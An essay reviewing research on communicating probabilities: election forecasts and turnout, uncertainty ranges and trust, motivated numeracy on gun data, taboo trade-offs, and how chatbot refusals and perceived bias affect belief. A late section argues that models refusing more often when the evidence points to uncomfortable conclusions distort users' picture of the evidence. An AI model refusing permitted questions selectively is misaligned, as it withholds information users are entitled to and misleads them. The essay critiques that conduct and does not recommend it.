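It may take decades to tell a skilled election forecaster from a lucky one. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, imagine a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time and a pundit who tosses a coin. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Finer comparisons take far longer. If the favourite really has an 89% chance every time, a forecaster who says 89% needs 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of beating one who says 85%.

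The state results add little, because errors in different states are correlated. If the correlation between any two states' errors were 0.2 (an invented figure), then by Grimmer and colleagues' formula, the results from 50 states and Washington, DC, would provide about as much information as five independent results. Nobody can prove from a handful of presidential elections that their method is the best. But a 95% standard is demanding, and a voter can reasonably act on weaker evidence, such as the factor of 16 above.

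### How 51.5% of the vote becomes an 84% chance

Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 51.5% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. She wins if her share is above 50%, which is one standard deviation below the expected share. On a bell curve, 84% of outcomes lie above that point, so she has an 84% chance of winning.

Newspapers usually report a margin of error of two standard deviations, so they could present a forecast that gives a candidate an 84% chance of winning as a vote share of "51.5%, plus or minus 3 points", which many would call a dead heat. The statistician Andrew Gelman works through a similar example in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout?* (2020). He points out that the problem isn't just one of perception, because even someone who understands probability perfectly has to reconcile "too close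 to call" with "84%".

The chance also depends heavily on the standard deviation, which is hard to estimate:

| Expected share | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 51.5% | 0.7 points | 98% |
| 51.5% | 1.5 points | 84% |
| 51.5% | 2.7 points | 71% |

These figures are invented and ignore the Electoral College, but they nearly reproduce the spread of the 2016 forecasts. Votamatic (2016), a polling-analysis site, explains that the poll-based models predicted Clinton would win essentially the same states, worth 323 electoral votes. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a better chance because it trusted the polls less. Wang wrote afterwards on the Princeton Election Consortium site that his estimate of the error shared by all the polls had been too low. He had set it in July, when it seemed a minor detail.

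Shared error links the states' results, so an underdog who wins one state is more likely to win others. Chance's *Epic Fail?*, an article in a statistics magazine, lists FiveThirtyEight's probabilities for Trump in three states that he unexpectedly won: 21.1% in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. His chance of winning all three would have been 0.8% if the results were independent and 16.5% if they were as closely linked as possible.

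### What people take a win probability to mean

Forecasts often give a candidate's vote share and chance of winning side by side, and readers can confuse the two. Time (2016) reported that FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 71.8% chance of winning and 48.5% of the popular vote. A reader who mistook the 71.8% for her vote share would have expected the biggest landslide in modern American history.

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how 4,151 Americans read forecasts of an invented Senate race. Each participant saw the expected vote share, the chance of winning, or both for a candidate who shared their views. Everyone then estimated both numbers. The table shows the average answers to two forecasts that the researchers treated as equivalent.

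| Forecast shown | Estimated vote share | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% forecast expected her to win by a landslide. Across all the forecasts, people who saw a chance of winning were also 7 points more certain, on a 100-point scale, about who would win. When estimating her vote share, about 9% of them gave almost exactly the chance of winning they had seen.

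Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, replied that the experiment showed the opposite of what Westwood and colleagues claimed, because people who saw probabilities were underconfident. Gelman couldn't see where Silver had found this, but the last column of the table shows that people who read "87%" put the candidate's chance at about 70%. Silver was right that they were underconfident, though they also expected too large a margin, as Westwood and colleagues had said.

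Replacing probabilities with vote shares wouldn't solve the problem, because people who saw only the vote share underestimated her chances by much more. Half of them also saw a margin of error of 2 points. Taken literally, that makes a candidate on 55% almost certain to win, so that half underestimated her chances even more than the table suggests.

Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found the same pattern in separate studies, which Gelman describes. In one from the 2016 campaign, people who saw Clinton's chance of winning expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, while the forecast vote share was 52.6%. Urminsky stresses that chance-of-winning and vote-share forecasts both mislead people, in opposite directions.

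Some statisticians want more probabilities reported, because readers often can't learn what they care about from a vote share. Bauer, Klima and colleagues (2021), in *Mundus vult decipi, ergo decipiatur*, propose that German media report the probabilities of events instead of party shares. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) recommends giving each candidate's chance of winning alongside the poll's predicted winner. In ranked-choice elections, voters rank the candidates, and it can be unclear who will be eliminated first even when the eventual winner is fairly clear.

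### Whether forecasts keep people at home

Misunderstanding a forecast matters more if it changes what people do. In a second experiment, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play an election game for money. Each player belonged to a team and could pay $1 to vote for it. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Compared with even odds, a forecast of 70% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a forecast of 90% reduced it by 6.9. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

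Those effects would be large enough to decide a close election, but the game differs greatly from a real election, where voters care about more than $2 and many vote out of duty. In national surveys going back to 1952, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but that is only a correlation. The game also showed no difference between the favourite's supporters and the underdog's. If forecasts hurt Clinton in particular, it was probably because her supporters saw more of them. Westwood and colleagues show that the main forecasting sites had left-leaning audiences.

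In four studies with 854 people in total, Urminsky and Shen found no significant effect of forecasts on whether people said they would vote. Westwood's team replied that 93% of participants in their own survey said they would vote, which leaves little room for a forecast to change the answer. Gelman thinks the null result is too noisy to settle the question and remains unsure whether forecasts affect turnout.

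A later experiment, *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024), took 498 people through ten simulated presidential elections each. Here, by contrast, people voted more as their own candidate's chances improved. With one type of chart, supporters of the Democrat voted about 9% of the time when the forecast gave the Democrat a 15% chance of winning, and 97% of the time when it gave 85%. Yang and colleagues caution against applying this to real elections, and the same caution should apply to the earlier game.

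The effect is even harder to study outside the laboratory. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a theoretical paper on prediction markets, argues that the same public probability can make the favourite's supporters complacent, attract people who want to back a winner, or motivate the other side to vote. It concludes that researchers often can't separate these effects. There is good evidence that people misread win probabilities, but only weak evidence that this changes elections.

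After the 98% forecast failed, HuffPost's forecaster wrote in an article for the Center for Politics that marketing such forecasts to the general public is "at best a disservice". That seems too strong as a rule for all probabilities, since the main fault in 2016 was that some forecasts were too extreme.

In 2024, critics complained that election forecasts weren't confident enough. Silver's final forecast was almost exactly 50–50, and critics said the forecasters had given up. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) compares forecasters with bookmakers, who offer even odds when two teams look equally good. Many partisans seem to have ignored the even odds. In an October 2024 survey reported in Bright Line Watch's *America confronts the state of its politics in 2024* (2024), 87% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats expected their own candidate to win. Some of them may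 have thought a win only slightly more likely than not, but 38% of the Republicans and 28% of the Democrats didn't expect the election to be close.

### Whether a range costs trust

An election forecast is about the future, whereas last year's unemployment or crime rate already has a true value that officials can only estimate. Officials and journalists often leave out the uncertainty in these estimates, partly because they fear that mentioning it will make people stop trusting the figures.

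*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000 people. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average trust across the three topics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

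| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal hedge | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had almost no effect on trust in the number, while the verbal hedge reduced it by one point. In the first four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal hedge lowered it by 0.55. A typical reader who saw the range trusted the number about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw no uncertainty, compared with the 29th percentile for a typical reader who saw the verbal hedge. The range had no clear effect on trust in the source.

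The fourth experiment used a more contested topic, migration from the European Union, and a nationally representative British sample. A fictitious news article said that 101,000 more people had arrived than left, and one version added a range of 68,000 to 132,000. Again, only the explicit verbal hedge significantly reduced trust in the number. People who disliked immigration trusted the figure less in every version, but they didn't react differently to the uncertainty than other participants did.

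The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of a real article, which said that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, the range made the figure seem slightly less certain, but it didn't measurably reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

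The BBC result is reassuring about ranges, although the people who chose to answer may have been unusually trusting. It is weak evidence about verbal hedges, because "estimated" is so mild that readers in the earlier experiments didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

The explicit hedge may have done badly partly because it was uninformative, not just because it was in words. "Somewhat higher or lower" could mean 10,000 people or half a million, so readers had good reason to trust the number less. A phrase such as "within about 5% either way" might do much better. The experiments therefore don't show that "very likely" reduces trust when a model applies it to a disputed claim.

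More worryingly, when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range in their second experiment, the number didn't seem any more or less uncertain to readers. Readers noticed that there was a range but apparently not how wide it was. A model should therefore explain what the width means. If it reports that serious violence fell by 25% in 2025, with a range from about 3% to 47%, it should add, "Serious violence may have barely fallen, or it may have fallen by almost half."

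Trust isn't the only thing that matters, because people should trust a weak figure less. A format that prevented this would mislead them.

### Later tests

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, repeated the test during the pandemic with 10,519 people in several countries. Showing ranges around COVID-19 statistics slightly lowered people's trust in the numbers but not in their source.

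Admitting uncertainty can still make a correction less persuasive. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) examines charts that correct partisans' mistaken beliefs about what the other party's supporters think. It cites an earlier study in which emphasising the uncertainty in the data weakened the correction. That loss may be worth accepting, since the alternative is to persuade people by overstating the evidence. The next section covers the separate problem of whether people reject a number because it conflicts with their politics.

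*The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes research on COVID-19 forecasts in which trust rose as people saw more forecasts, then levelled off, and fell when the display became too complicated.

### Formats with evidence behind them

For an official figure, the best-supported format is a central estimate followed by a numerical range, which Van der Bles and colleagues recommend. In their third experiment, on a fall in unemployment, "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but "116,000 (±99,000)" did, even though it contains the same information. The difference between the two formats didn't recur in the migration experiment.

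Frequencies, such as "in 100 elections like this one, she would win about 84", are a sensible way to state the probability of a single event. Westwood and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people understand frequencies better than a probability for a one-off event. The evidence from elections is thinner. Forecasters used frequency displays in 2020, and *Is there a middle ground in communicating uncertainty in election forecasts?* (2020) suggests that the displays may have helped some readers notice that Trump could win. But it also suggests that the displays changed little, because most readers probably still wanted a quick answer about who was ahead.

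Yang and colleagues compared four displays, including a short text summary, a plot of intervals, and a dotplot, in which each dot stands for one equally likely outcome. After each simulated election, participants chose which display to use for the next. By the end of the first experiment, 44% chose the text, 37% the dotplot and 18% the intervals. Participants' trust ratings differed much less between displays than their choices did. So a chatbot can present a forecast in a form that people will choose to use again without including a chart.

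Giving both the vote share and the chance of winning helps a little. When Westwood and colleagues showed people both, about 2% mistook one for the other, compared with 9% of those who saw only the chance of winning. However, people who saw both estimated the candidate's chance less accurately than people who saw only the chance of winning.

There is less evidence about the effect of stating the reason for uncertainty. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites earlier work in which a written confidence rating beside a forecast could affect people's decisions. Van der Bles and colleagues didn't test the effect of describing the quality of the evidence, but list it as a question for future research. A reason is still worth giving, because readers can then see what could change the number. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes several sources of uncertainty, including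 incomplete data and assumptions about the future, and readers can't tell from a percentage which of them is involved.

A model asked about the election in the earlier example could combine these formats:

> She'll probably win. I put her chance at 84%, so she would lose about 16 out of 100 elections like this one. I expect her to get 51.5% of the vote, but polls at this stage are often off by a point or two, and she could lose if they're off by that much this time.

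Each part has some support, but the combination would need its own test. None of the experiments described here used a chatbot, and people may react differently to one. A statistical office uses a published method to calculate the range around an unemployment figure, while a model's range may be largely its own judgement. Users can also question a chatbot about its estimate, which might increase their trust or show them how little evidence supports it.

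The experiments on official figures also never told people afterwards that a number had been wrong. Yang and colleagues did show participants the result of each election, and found that participants trusted a display more after correct forecasts and often more after forecasts that favoured their own candidate. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore lose some trust whenever an unlikely outcome occurred. A good test would show people a series of probabilities from a chatbot, tell them which claims turned out to be true, and measure whether they come to trust a well-calibrated model more than an overconfident one.

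## Why people reject numbers: gun-control data and sacred values

People can understand a number and still reject it. Some reject it because it helps the other political side, and others because they think nobody should put a number on that subject. Clearer evidence might persuade the first group, but it probably won't persuade the second.

### The same table about a skin cream and a gun ban

In 2013, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what it had found. Some people read that it tested a cream for skin rashes. Others read that it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't. Everyone saw the same four numbers, which Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, reprint. Here is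 one of the gun versions, with a last column that participants didn't see:

| | Crime fell | Crime rose | Share of cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

In these numbers, crime fell in a smaller share of the cities with a ban than of the cities without one. A reader in a hurry can easily miss this, because crime fell in 223 cities with a ban, more than the 75 where it rose and more than the 107 cities without a ban where it fell. Either comparison suggests that the ban worked, but the study included far more cities with a ban, so a reader has to compare shares. In the other gun version, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the same numbers favoured the ban.

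Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. Kahan and colleagues gave everyone a nine-question test of numeracy, or skill with numbers. Among the top-scoring tenth, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% did so for the gun table.

Politics seemed to explain the difference. Among people with low numeracy scores, those whose politics fitted the correct answer about guns were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among people with high scores, the gap was 45 points. Skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer fitted people's politics. Highly numerate liberal Democrats did 32 points better than less numerate ones when the data favoured the ban, but only 11 points better when the data went against it. For conservative Republicans, the advantage was 21 points when the data went against the ban and 3 points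 when they favoured it.

Kahan and colleagues call the cause identity-protective cognition, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way protects one's standing in a group. One voter's mistake about gun bans has almost no effect on the law, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues about guns can seriously damage that voter's standing with them. On this account, numerate partisans accept a quick reading of the table if it suits them and do the division only if it doesn't.

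Checking only the unwelcome answers can also be sensible. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that a ban reduces crime, trusts the study, and knows that her first glance at such a table is right 70% of the time. If her first glance suggests that the ban reduced crime, the chance that she has read the table correctly is

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 90%.

If her first glance suggests that the ban increased crime, the chance is

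(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 37%.

Even with no political loyalties, she would have good reason to check the second reading and not the first. Her remaining mistakes would still mostly favour the ban. So partisans who misread a table in their own side's favour may be protecting their identity, or just relying on what they already believed.

### What later studies found

The claim that numerate people are the most biased became famous, but it has mostly failed to replicate. It was uncertain even in the original data, where the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists ten attempts by other researchers to find the effect. One succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. In the largest attempt that Yu and Opfer describe, Emil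 Persson and colleagues registered their plan in advance, tested about 3,000 people in 2021, and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias.

Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters responded to early failures to replicate their result by arguing that the samples were too small and unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, after one of the original researchers confirmed that it would meet this criticism. They kept the original numbers and tested five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped equally whether the answer was welcome or not.

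On gun control, the pattern was reversed. Politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate half of participants and 2 points among the more numerate half, although the gap between the halves could be due to chance. Controlling for people's prior beliefs about the policy reduced the overall effect of politics only from 9.3 points to 8.1, so those beliefs don't seem to explain all of it.

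Some studies found no political bias. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all four topics, although the parties had argued bitterly over them.

Yu and Opfer's own experiment points to prior beliefs as the source of the bias. In their sample of 1,000 Americans, numeracy didn't increase the bias linked to party, but it did increase the bias linked to what people had said they believed about the topic. The same thing happened with the skin cream, which isn't tied to political identity. They hadn't planned this analysis, and participants' overall accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing, so the result is only suggestive.

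The remaining bias is fairly modest. If 45% of people correctly read a table whose result they dislike, Stagnaro and colleagues' estimate implies that about 54% would correctly read one whose result they like. This is a problem for anyone publishing figures about guns, but it doesn't support the conclusion that people who are good with numbers will use them only to defend their side.

Presenting the data more simply also seems to help. Yu and Opfer showed some people the data as two horizontal lines of equal length, coloured to show the share of cities where crime fell. This raised accuracy from 43% to 56%, and helped about as much with the gun-control data as with the skin-cream data. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, found that people's ideological bias dropped significantly when they saw a simpler version of a numerical problem. A chatbot should do the division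 itself rather than give four raw counts and leave the user to find the right comparison. It can say, "Crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of the cities without one."

### Do numbers bring the two sides together?

People sometimes give a partisan answer to a factual question without believing it. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree, such as how unemployment had changed under a president. In one experiment, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about 60%. When people could also earn something for admitting that they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported the same year that either paying people to be accurate or simply asking them to be significantly reduced partisan differences in what they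 said about the economy.

The payments for "don't know" suggest that many partisans have no firm belief and simply give an answer that favors their party. A user who angrily rejects a model's figure may therefore be less sure than they sound. But payments can't show exactly what people believe, since someone who wants the money may give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct. The effect also varies in size. In 2021 Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found that payments narrowed partisan gaps only modestly, so much of the disagreement they measured seemed to be sincere.

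Correct figures do change people's factual beliefs, including partisans'. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Americans Donald Trump's 2016 claim that crime was rising, and gave some of them FBI figures showing a long decline. The figures made Trump's supporters more accurate about crime but had no measurable effect on their support for him. In a series of experiments by Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, people who learned the true size of the immigrant population gave better estimates of it, but their views on immigration policy hardly changed.

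Good numbers can bring the two sides of a dispute closer on the facts, but may not bring them closer on policy, because policy views also depend on values. A voter can learn that fewer immigrants live in the country than she thought and still want stricter laws, because her reasons were about wages, culture or respect for the law.

Making forecasts may moderate people's political attitudes more than reading them does. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues have argued that forecasting tournaments have this moderating effect because stating a probability forces participants to take the other side's reasons seriously. A chatbot could try this by asking users for their own estimate before giving one. But people who join tournaments are unusually willing to be proved wrong, and the same exercise might have no effect on someone who asked a quick question about gun bans.

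### Taboo trade-offs and forbidden base rates

A supporter of gun control may welcome a table that favours a ban, but someone who thinks that nobody should put a price on a child's life will object to any price. Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for values that people refuse to compare with money or other ordinary goods.

Tetlock and four colleagues studied this refusal in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). In one experiment, people read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying $1 million for an operation to save a boy's life and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants were outraged if he refused to pay for the operation. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so at once. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, long thought improved their opinion of him. So people objected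 to weighing a life against money, even when he chose to save the life.

Real hospitals make this trade-off all the time, because $1 million spent on one operation can't be spent on other patients. If spending it on them would save three lives, the administrator is choosing between lives, as in the choice between boys. It may sometimes help to describe the trade-off that way. A model asked whether a safety law is worth $50 million could give the number of lives the money might save elsewhere, which some readers will find easier to accept than a price per life.

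Another experiment tested what Tetlock and colleagues call forbidden base rates. Participants advised an insurance executive on the price of fire insurance in several neighbourhoods. When they knew only that some neighbourhoods had more fires, most were willing to charge more there. When they also learned that the riskier neighbourhoods were mostly Black, many liberal participants refused to use the fire rates and were angry at an executive who did. In a follow-up, participants set prices for the neighbourhoods before learning their racial makeup. Those most committed to racial equality then tried to show they were fair-minded, for instance by expressing more interest in helping with anti-racist causes.

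The participants' refusal may have been rational. American insurers and lenders have a long history of denying service to Black neighbourhoods, and an executive could use fire rates as an excuse to do it again. But refusing to use fire rates doesn't change how often houses burn. If participants had gone further and said that the rates must be equal, they would have been using a view about fairness to answer a question of fact.

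### The market that lasted a day

The clearest political example of such outrage is the reaction to the Policy Analysis Market, a prediction market that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned to open in 2003. Traders would have bet on political, economic and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries, and the government would have used the prices as forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson helped design the market.

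On 28 July 2003, the senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the planned market at a press conference. Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". They pointed to examples on its website, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, and John Poindexter, the retired admiral who ran the office responsible, soon left. The controversy was worse because he had been at the centre of the Iran–Contra scandal in the 1980s and his office was already under attack for a mass-surveillance programme.

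One practical objection from critics was that a terrorist could bet on an attack and then carry it out, or make false bets to mislead the authorities. Hanson and others replied that the stakes would be too small to tempt anybody, and that an attacker who wanted to profit could already bet against airline shares. They seem right about the profit motive, but small stakes would also have made prices cheaper to manipulate. Trading never began, so nobody can say whether the forecasts would have been any good.

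The speed of the cancellation suggests that the practical objection wasn't decisive. The Pentagon could have removed the contracts on assassinations and kept those on economic growth. Hanson later analysed hundreds of press articles about the project and found that the better-informed ones tended to be more favourable. He had an interest in that result, but it fits the idea that many people were reacting to the thought of profiting from deaths rather than to the project's design.

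Taboos of this kind can weaken. Traders on Polymarket now bet openly on the war in Ukraine, although many people still find this repugnant.

### What experts won't say in public

Experts have taboos too. In 2021, Cory Clark and a dozen colleagues, including Tetlock, surveyed 470 psychology professors at American universities about ten conclusions that other professors had described as taboo, such as that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives and that biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people. The professors rated how confident they were in each conclusion, from 0 to 100, and how reluctant they would be to share their views on it.

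For each of the ten taboo conclusions, some professors were 100% sure it was true and others were 100% sure it was false. Unless they understood the statement differently, some of them were certain of something false. Professors who thought the taboo conclusions were more likely to be true also censored themselves more. Tenure protects professors from being dismissed for their opinions, but tenured professors censored themselves as much as untenured ones.

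If experts on one side of a question keep quiet, outsiders will misjudge the balance of opinion. Suppose that 40 of 100 professors believe a taboo conclusion and 60 don't, and that a quarter of the believers and three-quarters of the others state their view publicly. Outsiders will hear 10 professors in favour and 45 against, and think that 18% of the field accepts the conclusion instead of 40%. A language model trained on what professors publish will probably underestimate support for the conclusion too.

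The survey by Clark and colleagues is a good reason for a model to look at the evidence directly on such questions and rely less on how many experts have publicly taken each side. But a model shouldn't compensate for experts' silence by assuming that the silent ones are right. Only about a tenth of the invited professors took part, and those with strong feelings about censorship were probably more likely to reply.

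### When a probability shouldn't be stated

People who say a model shouldn't give a probability on a sensitive subject may have one of several objections, and each objection needs a different answer.

One objection to giving a number is that it would be falsely precise. This was a fair criticism of Grok's 75–85% estimate about Trump, which had no calculation or track record behind it. The remedy is a wider range or a narrower claim, or no number if neither helps. But the same standard should apply to subjects that aren't politically disputed. If a model would roughly estimate a law's effect on traffic, weak evidence isn't a good enough reason to refuse a rough estimate of a similar law's effect on immigration.

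Another objection is that people will misapply a true base rate to an individual. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 houses in one district burn each year, compared with 1 in 1,000 elsewhere. If one house in the district has new wiring and sprinklers that cut its risk by four-fifths, its risk is 0.4 in 1,000, well below the average elsewhere. An insurer that knew about these improvements and still charged the owner the district's rate would be making a factual mistake.

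Even if the insurer knows nothing else about the house, it may be unjust to charge its owner more because of the district's fire rate, for example if past discrimination left the district with bad housing. That is an objection to one use of the rate. The fire service also needs it to decide where to hand out smoke alarms, and campaigners need it to show that the district has a problem. A model can therefore give the rate, explain how little a user can infer from it about any one house, and let the user judge what prices are fair.

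However, stating a probability can itself cause harm. If a popular chatbot tells people that a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month, enough of them may withdraw their money to make it fail. If it tells people there is a 5% chance that a named teacher has abused a pupil, it could ruin an innocent person, even if 5% is a fair reading of the evidence. In these cases a model should decline to give a number and explain why.

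Most political claims are less dangerous in this way. Saying that a gun law probably saved lives doesn't change how many lives it saved. Statistics about ethnic or religious groups are the difficult cases, because some readers will use them to justify contempt however carefully the model words them. Nobody can calculate that harm precisely, but a user who gets no answer can easily find the same statistic on a website that leaves out the definitions, the causes and the uncertainty.

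### Why silence can mislead too

People draw conclusions from a refusal to answer, so refusing isn't neutral. The closest evidence comes from *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), in which 705 Americans checked political headlines with a chatbot. One chatbot used left-leaning news sites and wrote from a left-leaning viewpoint, and another did the same on the right. Each labeled headlines true, false or unverifiable. The table shows how much people's trust in the headlines changed, on a five-point scale. The first figure in each cell is from an experiment in which everyone used both chatbots, and the second is from one in which people chose a chatbot.

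| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93, +1.09 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "False" | −0.96, −1.02 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

In the first experiment, calling a true headline "unverifiable" reduced trust in it by about two-thirds as much as calling it "false". The second experiment didn't repeat that result, and not all of the changes for this verdict were statistically significant, so its effect is uncertain. But a model that declines to judge a claim may still change people's beliefs about it. Saying nothing may increase trust. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took false stories without a warning label to be true, apparently because other stories had one.

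If a model refuses more often when the evidence supports an uncomfortable conclusion, its refusals hint at that conclusion, and its answers also give a distorted picture of the evidence. Suppose users ask it 100 taboo questions, and the evidence supports the uncomfortable conclusion on 20 of them. The model refuses to answer 10 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80. A user who notices the pattern should think there is a 71% chance (10 in 14) that any given refusal hides an uncomfortable conclusion. A user who doesn't notice will see 86 answers, of which 10, or 12%, are uncomfortable, when the true share is 20%.

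A model can avoid both problems by deciding whether to answer before it works out which way the evidence points. It can do this with a rule such as "give no probabilities about crimes by named private individuals", but not with one such as "give no probabilities that could embarrass supporters of gun control".

### When people think the chatbot is biased

People judge the speaker as well as the number. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

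Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Others read the warning along with facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a real photograph of Altman with a leading politician from the other party. Another group read only that AI systems can be biased, without being told in which direction.

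| Warning before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a 95% range of 16% to 40%. It also reduced the share of people who gave up the belief entirely, from 34% to 22%. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally. After the warning, people wrote more and argued more instead of tuning out, which fits the idea that the warning made them defend their side.

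The general warning had no measurable effect on persuasion, though the data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 17%. So a chatbot can probably admit that it might be biased without losing much influence. Its makers have less control over what politicians and rival companies say about it. The most damaging accusations here consisted of true statements about OpenAI's chief executive.

If a model does lean towards one party, its users should discount what it says on political subjects, and a warning helps them do so. In the experiment, though, ChatGPT had instructions to persuade people on questions where economists mostly agree, so resisting it usually meant keeping a mistaken belief. Giving a probability for a disputed claim is a different task from persuading, and nobody has yet tested whether the same warnings make people ignore a model's probabilities.

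He and colleagues found that a chatbot's politics mattered much less. Even people who saw a chatbot as far from their own politics usually followed its verdicts. The main exception was that trust in true headlines far from people's politics rose less when the chatbot also seemed far from them. The results may differ because He and colleagues' participants saw only a list of news sites, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read an explicit accusation. People may also change their minds more easily about a headline than about an economic belief they have just defended.

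When people could choose their chatbot, though, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. If the public chooses the same way, each side will get most of its probabilities from a chatbot it already likes, and a well-calibrated model may never reach the people who would learn most from it. AI companies can't easily study this by having models play partisans. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that base models don't reproduce how people reason when they have a political stake in the answer.

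A model can give users a better reason to trust it by publishing results that disappoint each side. For example, RAND's estimates support child-access laws but not background checks. The model could show both estimates, and the data behind them, to a user who suspects it of favouring gun control. An experiment could easily test whether this restores any of the trust the warnings removed.
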